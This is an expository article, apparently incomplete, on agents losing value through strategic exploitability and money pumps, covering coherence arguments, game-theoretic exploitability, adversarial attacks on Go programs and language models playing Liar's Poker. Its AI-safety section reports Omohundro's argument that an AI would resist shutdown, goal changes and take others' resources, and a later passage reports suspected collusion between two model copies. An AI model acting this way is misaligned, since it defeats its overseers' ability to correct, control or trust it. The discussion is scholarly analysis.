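# Three ways an agent can be made to lose value: strategic exploitability, money pumps and manipulation

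## What it means for an agent to lose value, and why it is thought to matter

In decision theory and economics, an agent is anything that chooses between options and cares which it gets, such as a person, a firm or, on many accounts, a computer program. An agent loses value when it ends up with less of what it cares about than it could have had. Writers on artificial intelligence often call such losses "exploitation", though they can happen in quite different ways. Some of these writers predict that capable AI systems will avoid exploitation and will therefore come to behave as maximizers of expected utility.

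Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors always chooses rock, with £1 staked on each round. Her opponent notices after a few rounds and switches to paper, and she loses £50 over the next fifty rounds. She loses because her play is predictable, even though she wants to win, knows the rules and has not been lied to.

A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers him free swaps, first to onion and then to mushroom, and he accepts both. He is back to mushroom, with one penny less. The example comes from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of AI. Such a sequence of trades is called a money pump. Each trade is acceptable to the agent by its own preferences,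 but together they leave it with something it ranks below what it could have kept.

A buyer needs a machine part that the shop across the road sells for £40. A salesman tells him the going price is £60 and sells him one for £55. The buyer prefers to pay less, and the purchase is sensible given what he believes about the price, but that belief is false and he loses £15 by acting on it.

The three agents need different remedies. The rock player should vary her choices so that nobody can predict them. The diner has to give up at least one of his three preferences, and checking prices would not help him. The buyer should have checked the price across the road, since more consistent preferences would not have helped him.

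### Preference, utility and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring one option to another as taking the first to be more desirable or more worth choosing. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgment that explains choices, while a tradition in economics identifies it with the choices themselves. The philosopher Adam Bales adopts the second, behavioural view in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) because he aims to predict what AI systems do. His paper is the most careful statement of the argument this section leads up to.

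A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. No such function exists for the diner, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion.

Choices under risk depend on how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking alone doesn't show. The standard way to measure this uses lotteries. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The zero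 and the unit are arbitrary (with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would get 4), so one person's utilities cannot simply be compared with another's.

The sum in that example is an expected utility. In general, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*),

where *s* runs over the ways the world might be, Cr(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to each, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* and the world is that way. Say an orange is worth two apples to someone and a plum half an apple, and a stranger offers her a coin toss in exchange for one apple: an orange on heads, three plums on tails. The toss is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, so she should take it. Expected-utility maximization is choosing the option with the highest such sum, under one fixed utility function. An agent is coherent if its preferences and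 beliefs fit that description.

### The four axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit. They considered preferences over gambles with known probabilities, and their result, in its modern form, rests on four conditions:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C.
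3. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers some chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is identical.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B when A is likely enough, and prefers the certain B when C is likely enough.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Savage, and then Anscombe and Aumann, later extended the result to agents that have to form their own probabilities, as a bettor does about a horse race.

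According to the theorem, an agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it were computing expected utilities, whether or not it actually computes them. The axioms do not mention loss. If someone violates independence, her preferences cannot be represented as maximizing the expected value of any utility function, but whether she will ever lose anything as a result is a further question.

The two are connected by the idea of a dominated strategy, a plan for which another available plan is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She is left with five apples and one orange. However she values oranges against apples, she has done badly, because if she had made no trades she would have three more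 apples and just as many oranges.

Always choosing rock, by contrast, is not dominated, because it is the best strategy against an opponent who always chooses scissors. Whether the rock player loses depends on how the opponent plays.

### A loss needs a benchmark and an owner

We call something a loss by comparing it with what the agent could have had. For Alice and the diner, the comparison is with what they held before they began to trade. For the buyer, it is with the price across the road. For the rock player, it is with breaking even on average, which she could have done by choosing at random.

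The benchmark for a loss is less obvious than these cases suggest. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline to take her to Paris and back. She ends up where she started with less money, and the airline could claim to have pumped her, but she has lost nothing if she wanted the trip. An outside observer therefore cannot identify a loss from the sequence of trades alone. The observer must also know what the agent cares about, which may include how it got where it is as well as where it ends up.

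An agent can also lose value without anyone else gaining it. One might ask why it is bad for a penny to move from one person to another. Yudkowsky answers by letting the penny represent the time the diner lost while slices were moved around in a circle, which nobody else gained.

The diner and the buyer act for themselves, so there is little question of whose loss it is. An AI agent usually acts for a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf it works, and one can lose value when the other does not. Suppose a firm sends an AI agent to order the machine part, and training has left the agent with a preference for closing orders quickly and none about price. If the agent pays £55, the firm is £15 poorer, but the agent has lost nothing by its own preferences. Conversely, an agent that prefers to go on running loses by its own preferences when the firm switches it off, even if the firm is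 better off for it.

Some systems may have no preferences of the relevant kind. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that coherence arguments apply only to agents whose choices could thwart their preferences. A program without such preferences could still lose its principal a great deal of money.

### The argument from exploitation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first shape. Von Neumann and his successors began with axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, saw that this would not do for machines, since there is no particular reason why an AI system that came about in some complicated way should obey anybody's axioms. He thought it much stronger to show that disobeying them has a cost. So he recast the theory in terms of "vulnerabilities",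 meaning anything that burns up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. By resources he meant space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work), on the ground that almost any goal requires them. Yudkowsky developed the argument with dominated strategies in place of vulnerabilities. Bales, who concludes that it fails in its simple form, set out its premises explicitly, and it runs roughly as follows:

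1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms can be exploited: some series of choices, each acceptable to it, leads it to a sure loss.
2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not be open to exploitation.
3. So sufficiently capable AI agents will satisfy the four axioms.
4. Any agent that satisfies the four axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility.
5. So sufficiently capable AI agents will act as if they maximize expected utility.

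Step 4 is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The weight falls on premises 1 and 2.

The usual method for premise 1 is to take the axioms one at a time and look for a losing series of trades. The pizza example does this for transitivity. For independence, Yudkowsky adapts an experiment known as the Allais paradox. Most people choose $1 million for certain over a 90% chance of $5 million, but choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first requirement.

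To turn this into a loss, he imagines a switch with two settings, A for a certain $1 million and B for a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A, and a coin toss will decide whether the player gets nothing or whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss, she is in effect choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. She wins the toss and is now choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have given her the same $1 million and saved her two cents.

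The same method works on beliefs. Someone who gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70% values a ticket that pays 0.8 apples on either result at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. He will trade a whole apple for it and get 0.8 back, however the coin lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that these arguments are intuitive, not proofs. It is disputed whether every axiom has a corresponding series of trades that would make an agent violating it lose value. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that an AI agent would have to accept such trades if it violated completeness.

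Premise 2 has more than one source of support. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, argued that agents in a market have an incentive to find another agent's irrationalities and use them to take its money. Competing species do something similar in nature, so selection tends to weed the irrationalities out. But these pressures reach only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. A system able to examine and rewrite itself could look for weaknesses that no one has yet found, and Omohundro expected it to remove them wherever this did not take too many resources. Bales adds that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, and an agent that accepts sure losses is not very competent.

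Yudkowsky states the conclusion more cautiously than step 5 does. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and he claims only that if people could not see an advanced machine making circular choices, the obvious candidate for how it would look to them is, at least approximately, an expected utility maximizer.

### Why the conclusion matters for AI safety

If the conclusion holds, it allows predictions about machines that nobody has built yet, some of them unwelcome. Omohundro's example is a robot whose utility is the number of chess games it wins. It cannot win any more games once it is switched off, so its utility function favours almost any future in which it keeps running. This gives it a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if no programmer gave it a goal of surviving. It has a similar reason to resist changes to its goals, since a later version with a different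 utility function would work towards something other than chess. More resources would also help it win, including resources that currently belong to others.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) attributes these tendencies to sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", unless something explicitly counteracts them. The claim is this general because it rests on the argument from exploitation. On Omohundro's account, even a system built from neural networks, with no utility function, would shed its irrationalities as it improved and end up acting like the chess robot, so an engineer could not prevent that behaviour just by leaving out the utility function. Whether the argument is sound therefore matters in practice to people who want AI systems that their operators can correct and shut down.

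Much depends on what "exploited" means here. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro said a system is exploited when it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". The rock player, the diner and the buyer all meet this definition, and his own examples are just as mixed. A man who drives in a circle because he prefers each city to the last has the diner's problem. The adversary who studies an agent's habits and homes in on a weakness could be the opponent who switches to paper. Omohundro also imagined a malicious arsonist whose suggestion turns a book-loving agent into a burner of books, which is manipulation. He also described a bird that came back every day for a month to fight its reflection in a car bumper. He attributed this to a flaw in the bird's preferences, but one could equally say that the bird had a false belief, since it took the reflection for a rival.

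The demonstrations behind premise 1 all concern trades that the agent accepts because of how its own preferences or probabilities relate to each other. Premise 2 is appealing partly because of the broader idea that a capable agent will not let others take what it has in any way, including by outguessing it or lying to it. The argument is valid only if "exploited" means the same thing in both premises.

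## Exploitability in games: losing to an opponent who knows your strategy

Game theory has an exact measure for the kind of loss the rock player suffers, called exploitability. It is how much less her strategy would earn against the opponent worst for it than the safest strategy would earn against the opponent worst for that one. The measure takes her preferences and information as given.

### Best responses, equilibrium and the value of a game

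A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves. It may involve chance, such as "rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter of the time each". We write u₁(σ₁, σ₂) for what player 1 earns on average when she follows strategy σ₁ and her opponent follows σ₂. A best response to σ₂ is any strategy that maximizes this average. The best response to someone who always chooses rock is to always choose paper. If the opponent chooses all three moves with equal probability, every strategy is a best response, because they all earn zero on average.

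A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3.

The game is also zero-sum, which means that whatever one player wins the other loses. In a finite zero-sum game for two players, we can say what the game is worth. Suppose player 1 has to announce her strategy and player 2 then picks the reply that is worst for her. Alternatively, suppose player 2 has to announce first. Announcing looks like a handicap, but von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that, as long as the players announce only the odds and not the move itself, it makes no difference:

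max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = *v*.

The number *v* is the minimax value of the game. An equilibrium strategy earns at least *v* on average against any opponent. *Student of Games*, a 2021 paper on a program that learns both chess-like and poker-like games, calls this playing "perfect defence".

The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, and a player can guarantee it only by choosing each move with equal probability. If she chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, she earns *p* − *s* on average against rock, *s* − *r* against paper and *r* − *p* against scissors. These three numbers add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless all three are zero, which requires *r* = *p* = *s*. Larger games need a computer, which can use linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints,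 to find the probabilities that give the highest guaranteed payoff whatever the opponent plays.

### Exploitability and NashConv

The exploitability of a strategy is the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff:

ε(σ₁) = *v* − min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines exploitability this way. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it from the opponent's side, as what a best-responding opponent earns minus what that opponent would earn in equilibrium. The two definitions give the same number in a two-player zero-sum game.

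For example, a player might choose rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1.

| Opponent always plays | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Opponent's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Rock | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Scissors | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The best response is to play paper every time, since playing either of the other moves some of the time would lower the opponent's average payoff. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.3. At £1 a round, she can expect to lose £30 over a hundred rounds to an opponent who has worked out her odds. The player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum in this game.

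The opponent in this calculation knows the player's odds but not her next move. If he knew her next move, he would win every round, whatever her odds. Exploitability measures the worst case, so it may differ from what a player has actually lost. For example, the same 50/30/20 player wins 0.1 a round on average against someone who always plays rock.

Researchers often report a single figure for a pair of strategies, or for a whole table of players. NashConv adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else stays put:

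NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ [ max over σᵢ′ of uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ],

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player *i*. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Papers use "exploitability" for either this sum, also called NashConv, or its average over the players. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, which describes a software library for research on games, and Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, divide NashConv by the number of players. *Student of Games* and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also average over the two players. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) and *Easy as ABCs* (2024) use "exploitability" for the sum. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent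 Reinforcement Learning*, call the sum NashConv and say that poker researchers called it exploitability.

If two 50/30/20 players meet, their exploitabilities sum to 0.6 and average 0.3. If one of them meets a player who chooses evenly, the sum is 0.3 and the average is 0.15, although her strategy hasn't changed. Published figures for the same play can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they give the sum or the average. For this reason, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), an attempt to reproduce earlier results, uses the average throughout.

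### When the opponent's gain is not the player's loss

In a zero-sum game, the player loses whatever the opponent gains from a best response. Most interactions are not zero-sum. Suppose two friends want to have lunch together at one of two cafés, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Ann always goes to the north café. Bea learns this and goes there too, which is her best response. Both gain 1, and Ann is better off because Bea could predict her.

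If Ann goes north and Bea goes south, NashConv is 2 because each could gain 1 by switching, but neither is taking anything from the other. NashConv can also be zero when both could do better. Suppose the south café has better food and meeting there is worth 2 to each. Meeting at the north café is still an equilibrium because neither gains by going south alone, yet each gets 1 less than if they met at the south café.

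Playing an equilibrium strategy also protects a player less in such games. *Student of Games* points out that in a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. This does not hold for the friends, who miss each other if Ann follows the equilibrium in which they meet at the north café and Bea follows the one in which they meet at the south café. A game with three or more players can have the same problem even if it is zero-sum.

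Buying, selling and negotiating are rarely zero-sum, since both sides can gain from a deal. When an AI agent does these things, NashConv measures how far the parties are from equilibrium, and we have to calculate separately what the agent or its principal has lost.

### Failing to profit from a weak opponent

A player with an exploitability of zero can still win less than she could against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal probability only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, when she could win every round by playing paper.

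Timbers and colleagues measured how much this matters in Leduc poker, a miniature game with six cards. They used CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting its play to reduce regret over past choices. After 1,000 rounds, its exploitability was about 0.00001. They then had it play an agent trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method that isn't designed to reach equilibrium. This agent was weak, with a NashConv of 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who acts at random. CFR+ won, but it collected only 30% of what a best response would have won. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, it collected 87%.

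A player can end up with less than she could have had by losing a bet or by winning less than was possible, but the two problems call for opposite remedies. She becomes less exploitable by making herself hard to predict, whereas she profits from a weak opponent by predicting his play and shifting towards the best response, which usually makes her own play more exploitable. Match results can't separate the two problems, because a program that wins narrowly may be either very safe or very easy to beat.

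### A coherent player can be fully exploitable

A player who wants to win and is certain that her opponent will choose scissors maximizes her expected utility by always choosing rock, but her exploitability is still 1.

Pearce's lemma, named after the economist David Pearce, is the result that in a finite two-player game, every strategy that is not strictly dominated is a best response to some belief about what the opponent will do. A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy, which may be a random mixture of strategies, earns more against every play by the opponent. Suppose the opponent can go left or right, and a player has three options. The first pays 3 if the opponent goes left and 0 if he goes right, the second pays 0 if he goes left and 3 if he goes right, and the third pays 1 either way. Neither of the first two options beats the third in both cases, but tossing a coin to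 choose between them pays 1.5 on average whichever way the opponent goes, so the third option is strictly dominated. If the third option paid 2 either way, it would not be strictly dominated, and it would be the best response for a player who thought left and right equally likely.

The lemma follows from the minimax theorem. If a strategy is not a best response to any belief about the opponent, then for each belief the player has an alternative that she expects to earn more. We can define a zero-sum game in which she picks an alternative, the opponent picks how he will play, and her payoff is the amount by which the alternative beats the original strategy. If the opponent had to announce his odds first, she could always get a positive expected payoff. By the minimax theorem, she can also guarantee a positive expected payoff when she announces first. So one strategy, perhaps a mixture, beats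 the original against everything the opponent might do, which means the original is strictly dominated.

No strategy in rock-paper-scissors is strictly dominated, so every strategy, with exploitability anywhere from 0 to 1, maximizes expected utility under some belief about the opponent. The 50/30/20 player, for example, may expect her opponent to play each move with equal probability. All her options then have the same expected utility, so any mix of them is optimal.

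Maximizing expected utility can lead to predictable play. Suppose a player thinks her opponent will choose rock with probability 34% and the other two with 33% each. Paper then has an expected gain of 0.34 − 0.33 = 0.01, rock has 0 and scissors has −0.01. She therefore chooses paper every time, which gives her an exploitability of 1 even though her beliefs are almost even. She may change her choice once she starts losing, but if she bases each choice on past rounds using a fixed rule with no randomness, an opponent who knows the rule can still predict it. Randomizing evenly would protect her, but the four axioms don't require it.

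An agent can also be vulnerable to a money pump without being exploitable in a particular game. The diner with circular preferences over pizza could roll a die to choose among rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. His exploitability in that game would be zero, but the waiter could still use his pizza preferences to take his penny.

A player who follows a strictly dominated strategy is not maximizing expected utility, provided the payoffs really are her utilities, because no belief about the opponent can justify her choice. A high exploitability score does not show that a strategy is strictly dominated, but researchers can test for dominance directly. The *OpenSpiel* library includes an algorithm that checks whether a mixture dominates a given action.

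### Measuring exploitability in games of different sizes

In a small game, a computer can find the exact best response to a fixed strategy by linear programming or by searching every position. Timbers and colleagues report that this takes 30 microseconds for Leduc poker. The computation is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has around 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit version has around 10¹⁶⁰ and Go around 10¹⁷⁰, too many for any computer to search in full.

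For such games, researchers estimate exploitability by training an opponent. They freeze the agent they want to test, so that it becomes part of the opponent's environment, like the shuffling of the cards. They then train the opponent by reinforcement learning to win as much as it can, and measure its average winnings. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. The method is also slow. In Leduc poker, it took Timbers and colleagues 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact calculation.

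Local best response, an older shortcut for poker, needs no training. As *OpenHoldem* (2020) explains, it looks only one action ahead and assumes that both players will just check or call from then on. Timbers and colleagues compared it with the trained opponent on a simplified but still large version of two-player hold'em, using crude strategies whose NashConv they could calculate by hand. Each method badly underestimated the NashConv of one strategy. A player who acts at random has a NashConv of 8.80 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). The trained opponent found 8.71 of this, and local best response found only 5.69. A player who always calls has a NashConv of 2.33. The trained opponent found 1.61 of this, and local best response found 2.31 because its assumption about future play happened to be correct.

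A failed search for weaknesses is even harder to interpret. Timbers and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by playing against itself, and then trained an opponent to beat it. In chess, the opponent learned to beat an early version of the program but not the later ones. They suspected that it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the opponent learned to beat the program reliably however much they let the program search, though the weakness took longer to find when the program searched more. The opponent won by steering the game towards a nearly full board, where the program misjudged the final count. But human players would have removed the dead stones and declared AlphaZero the winner.

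Stronger evidence came from Go in 2022, when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. These opponents won most of their games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though they were not good at Go in general. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, two based on training against attacks and one on a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

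In games like chess and Go, exploitability can also fail to separate strong players from weak ones. A player who can be beaten by one brilliant line of play and a player who resigns on the first move may have the same exploitability, since a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. Games with hidden cards, such as poker, need different methods. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, write that search in the style of AlphaZero cannot minimize exploitability in these games, and that the solvers that can typically do not scale to very complex games or to many players.

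### Solly and the language models at Liar's Poker

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) applied the trained-opponent test to Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker. Each player holds a private row of digits and bids on how often a digit occurs across all hands, such as "four 2s". The others must raise the bid or challenge it. When everyone challenges, the bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays each one unit if it was wrong. Solly learned a reduced version, with three digits per hand drawn from 1 to 3, by playing against itself. Over 100 hands at a table with two people who had played the game on Wall Street, it won 0.17 units a hand with a standard error of 0.15, so the result is compatible with equal skill.

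The researchers then froze Solly and trained a separate opponent for each seat to beat it. In the three-player game, each opponent played against two copies of Solly. It earned about 1.0 unit a round against a version of Solly with very little training, and about 0.25 against later versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. In the two-player game, Solly lost $12 per 100 hands (0.12 units a hand) to its trained opponent, with a standard error of $3 per 100 hands.

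These scores are the trained opponent's average winnings, and Dewey and colleagues treat them as a lower bound. In the two-player game, they come close to exploitability as defined above, provided the players share the opening seat about equally, since the value of the game then averages out to zero. The three-player score has a different meaning, because the game has no single value to compare it with. It estimates what one player gains by leaving a table where all three play like Solly. The two copies of Solly pay for this gain between them, so each loses about 0.125 units a round. (Some of the trained opponent's winnings presumably came from bluffing, which raises the question of whether they belong under deception.)

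The three-player score also doesn't cover two opponents whose strategies work together. When Solly played two copies of OpenAI's o3 model, one copy won 15 points per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues suspect a subtle form of collusion. Both copies bid by the same rule, so one could infer the other's hand from its bid. The test was preliminary, and most of the winner's gain came from the other copy.

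The model o3 played much like the coherent but predictable player. It worked out the probabilities of the unknown digits, chose the bid with the highest expected value, and generally assumed nobody was bluffing. In two-player games, it lost $9 per 100 hands to Solly, and the older GPT-4.1 lost $19. Later models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also lost when they played without help. These results are all against one opponent. Dewey and colleagues thought people who adapt would easily beat such models in a game with several players, but they trained no best responses to the models, so the models' exploitability remains unknown.

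### What language models believe and what they play

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked inside language models for the cause of their weak play. In their simplest experiment, a model repeatedly plays a game against an opponent who chooses between two actions, A and B, with fixed probabilities. The model has the same two actions. Its prompt includes the payoffs, the history of play and a statement that all players want as many points as possible. The model has to infer the opponent's probabilities and choose accordingly.

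Sobotka and colleagues estimated each model's belief about those odds by asking it directly and by training a probe, a simple linear predictor, to read the odds from the model's internal activity. They used three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The probe was generally more accurate than the models' own answers, and the researchers call this difference an observation-belief gap. In longer games, both kinds of belief increasingly departed from Bayes' rule in how they responded to new evidence.

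They also found that the model often earned less than it could have by acting on its own beliefs. For each of 1,000 games, they calculated what the model would have earned by making the best response to the belief they had decoded, and in about 95% of games this was more than it actually earned. Llama's play closed 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play. Acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The shortfall was partly due to a preference for the letter A. The models often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B.

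A probe may find information that researchers can extract but the model doesn't use as a belief. When the researchers pushed the models' internal activity in the direction the probe had identified, the models' choices shifted in some games, but unreliably. This concern applies less to the beliefs that the models stated in words, and best responses to those beliefs also earned more than the models' own play. The gap is smaller in some newer systems. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

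The payoff comparison measures the points a model misses against an opponent that plays with fixed odds and isn't trying to beat it. An even-handed rock-paper-scissors player has the same kind of loss when it only draws on average against an opponent who always plays rock. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit the models' habits, for instance by cooperating early, cheating in the middle rounds, which the models represent less clearly, and cooperating again at the end. Measuring that risk would require training an opponent against the models, as Dewey and colleagues did against Solly.

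The comparison is still relevant to coherence. The player who always chooses rock because she expects scissors acts correctly on a mistaken belief, whereas these models often had a fairly accurate belief and chose an action that did not follow from it, given the goal in the prompt. Better information about the opponent would not by itself fix this. When the researchers wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve.

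## Money pumps against cyclic preferences, and whether language models have such preferences

An agent with cyclic preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it owns A and would pay slightly more than $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. A trader who owns B and C offers it C in exchange for A and $1. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts. It then pays $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. Now it has A again and is $3 poorer. The trader has B and C again and can repeat the same trades.

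The trader didn't have to outguess the agent or tell it anything false. Besides the goods and some knowledge of the agent's preferences, he needed:

- repeated access, because a single swap leaves the agent with something it prefers to what it had;
- preferences that stay the same until the last swap;
- an agent that judges each trade on its own, by comparing what it holds with what he offers;
- an agent without the kind of memory or foresight that would make it stop.

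Cyclic preferences can come from ordinary rules of thumb. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series that ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24. Some people ignored the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and took the bigger prize. But when they compared the two ends of the series, the difference in chances was too big to ignore, and they took the gamble with the better chance. These choices form a cycle, and the same people would repeat it if asked again.

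### Agents that look ahead

An agent that foresees all three offers can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards from the last one. If it holds B at that point, it will pay $1 for A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A and $3 less, while keeping C would leave it with C and only $1 less. It prefers C to A, so it will keep C. Knowing this, it can safely make the first swap. It ends up with C for $1, which it prefers to what it started with.

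The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that this escape depends on the trader giving up when the agent refuses. Suppose the trader will visit three times, each time offering, for $1, whichever item the agent prefers to the one it is holding. On the last visit the agent will accept, whatever it holds. Now suppose it holds C on the second visit. If it refuses, it will swap C for B on the last visit and end up with B. If it accepts, it will get B now and swap that for A on the last visit, paying one dollar more in total. It accepts, because it prefers A to B by more than a dollar.

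The same reasoning applies to the first visit. If the agent refuses, it will end up with B and $2 less. If it accepts, it will end up with A and $3 less, which it prefers. So it accepts and ends up paying $3 for what it already had, which it can foresee from the start. If the trader were to visit 300 times, the same reasoning would cost the agent $300.

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has a shorter version, in which the agent pays at the beginning. The agent can pay $1 to keep A for good, or move on. If it moves on, it can take B, or move on again to a choice between A and C. At the third choice it would take C, which it prefers to A. It prefers B to C, so it would take B at the second choice. It prefers A to B, so it pays the dollar at the first. But it could have had A for nothing by moving on twice and then choosing A.

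Both pumps depend on the agent predicting its own later choices by this kind of backward reasoning. In Gustafsson's version, the agent has to assume that it would still follow its preferences at a point it could only reach by making a mistake, and one could doubt that assumption. Still, these agents lose money because they look ahead, so foresight alone isn't a general defence.

### Agents that stick to a plan or stop trading

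The philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice, which means choosing a plan and carrying it out even if one later prefers to depart from it. A resolute agent in Gustafsson's example can plan to move on twice and take A. It then gets A for free, though at the end it must turn down C, which it prefers to A.

Critics ask why a rational agent would act against its current preference just because it made a plan earlier. This worry may matter less for a machine, since a designer could build an agent that always carries out its plans. But a resolute agent still has to pick a plan, and the plans in this example lead to A, B, C, or A with a dollar less. It can avoid a sure loss by ruling out the last, because A alone is better. Its preferences among the other three outcomes are cyclic, though, so it can't rank them to choose a plan.

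A simpler reply is that a person who had paid $3 to get back to A would notice and stop dealing with the trader. That limits the loss from one trader, but several traders could each take a little over several years, and the agent may not connect their offers. An AI agent may be worse off if it keeps no record between conversations. A firm may also run thousands of copies of the same model, so a trader who discovers a cycle in one copy can try it on the others.

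Memory helps if the agent uses it well. Suppose an agent turns down any swap that would leave it with something it ranks below anything it has held before. If it starts with A, it will pay $1 to swap A for C, which it prefers, but will then refuse to swap C for B, because it ranks B below A, which it used to have. This agent never ends up with less than it could have kept. Yet if we offer it each pair separately, it still takes A over B, B over C and C over A.

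The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden studied this gap in *On Money Pumps* (2001). They asked what must be true of an agent's choices if no trader can pump it, and found that the requirement is much weaker than the axioms of expected utility. In particular, the choices don't have to come from one fixed ranking. This is a problem for the argument from exploitation, which infers from an agent's safety that its preferences satisfy the axioms. The agent with a good memory is safe because of how it handles a series of trades, and its preferences are as cyclic as ever. (Preferences with gaps in them give rise to another kind of pump, which needs no cycle.)

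### Dutch books

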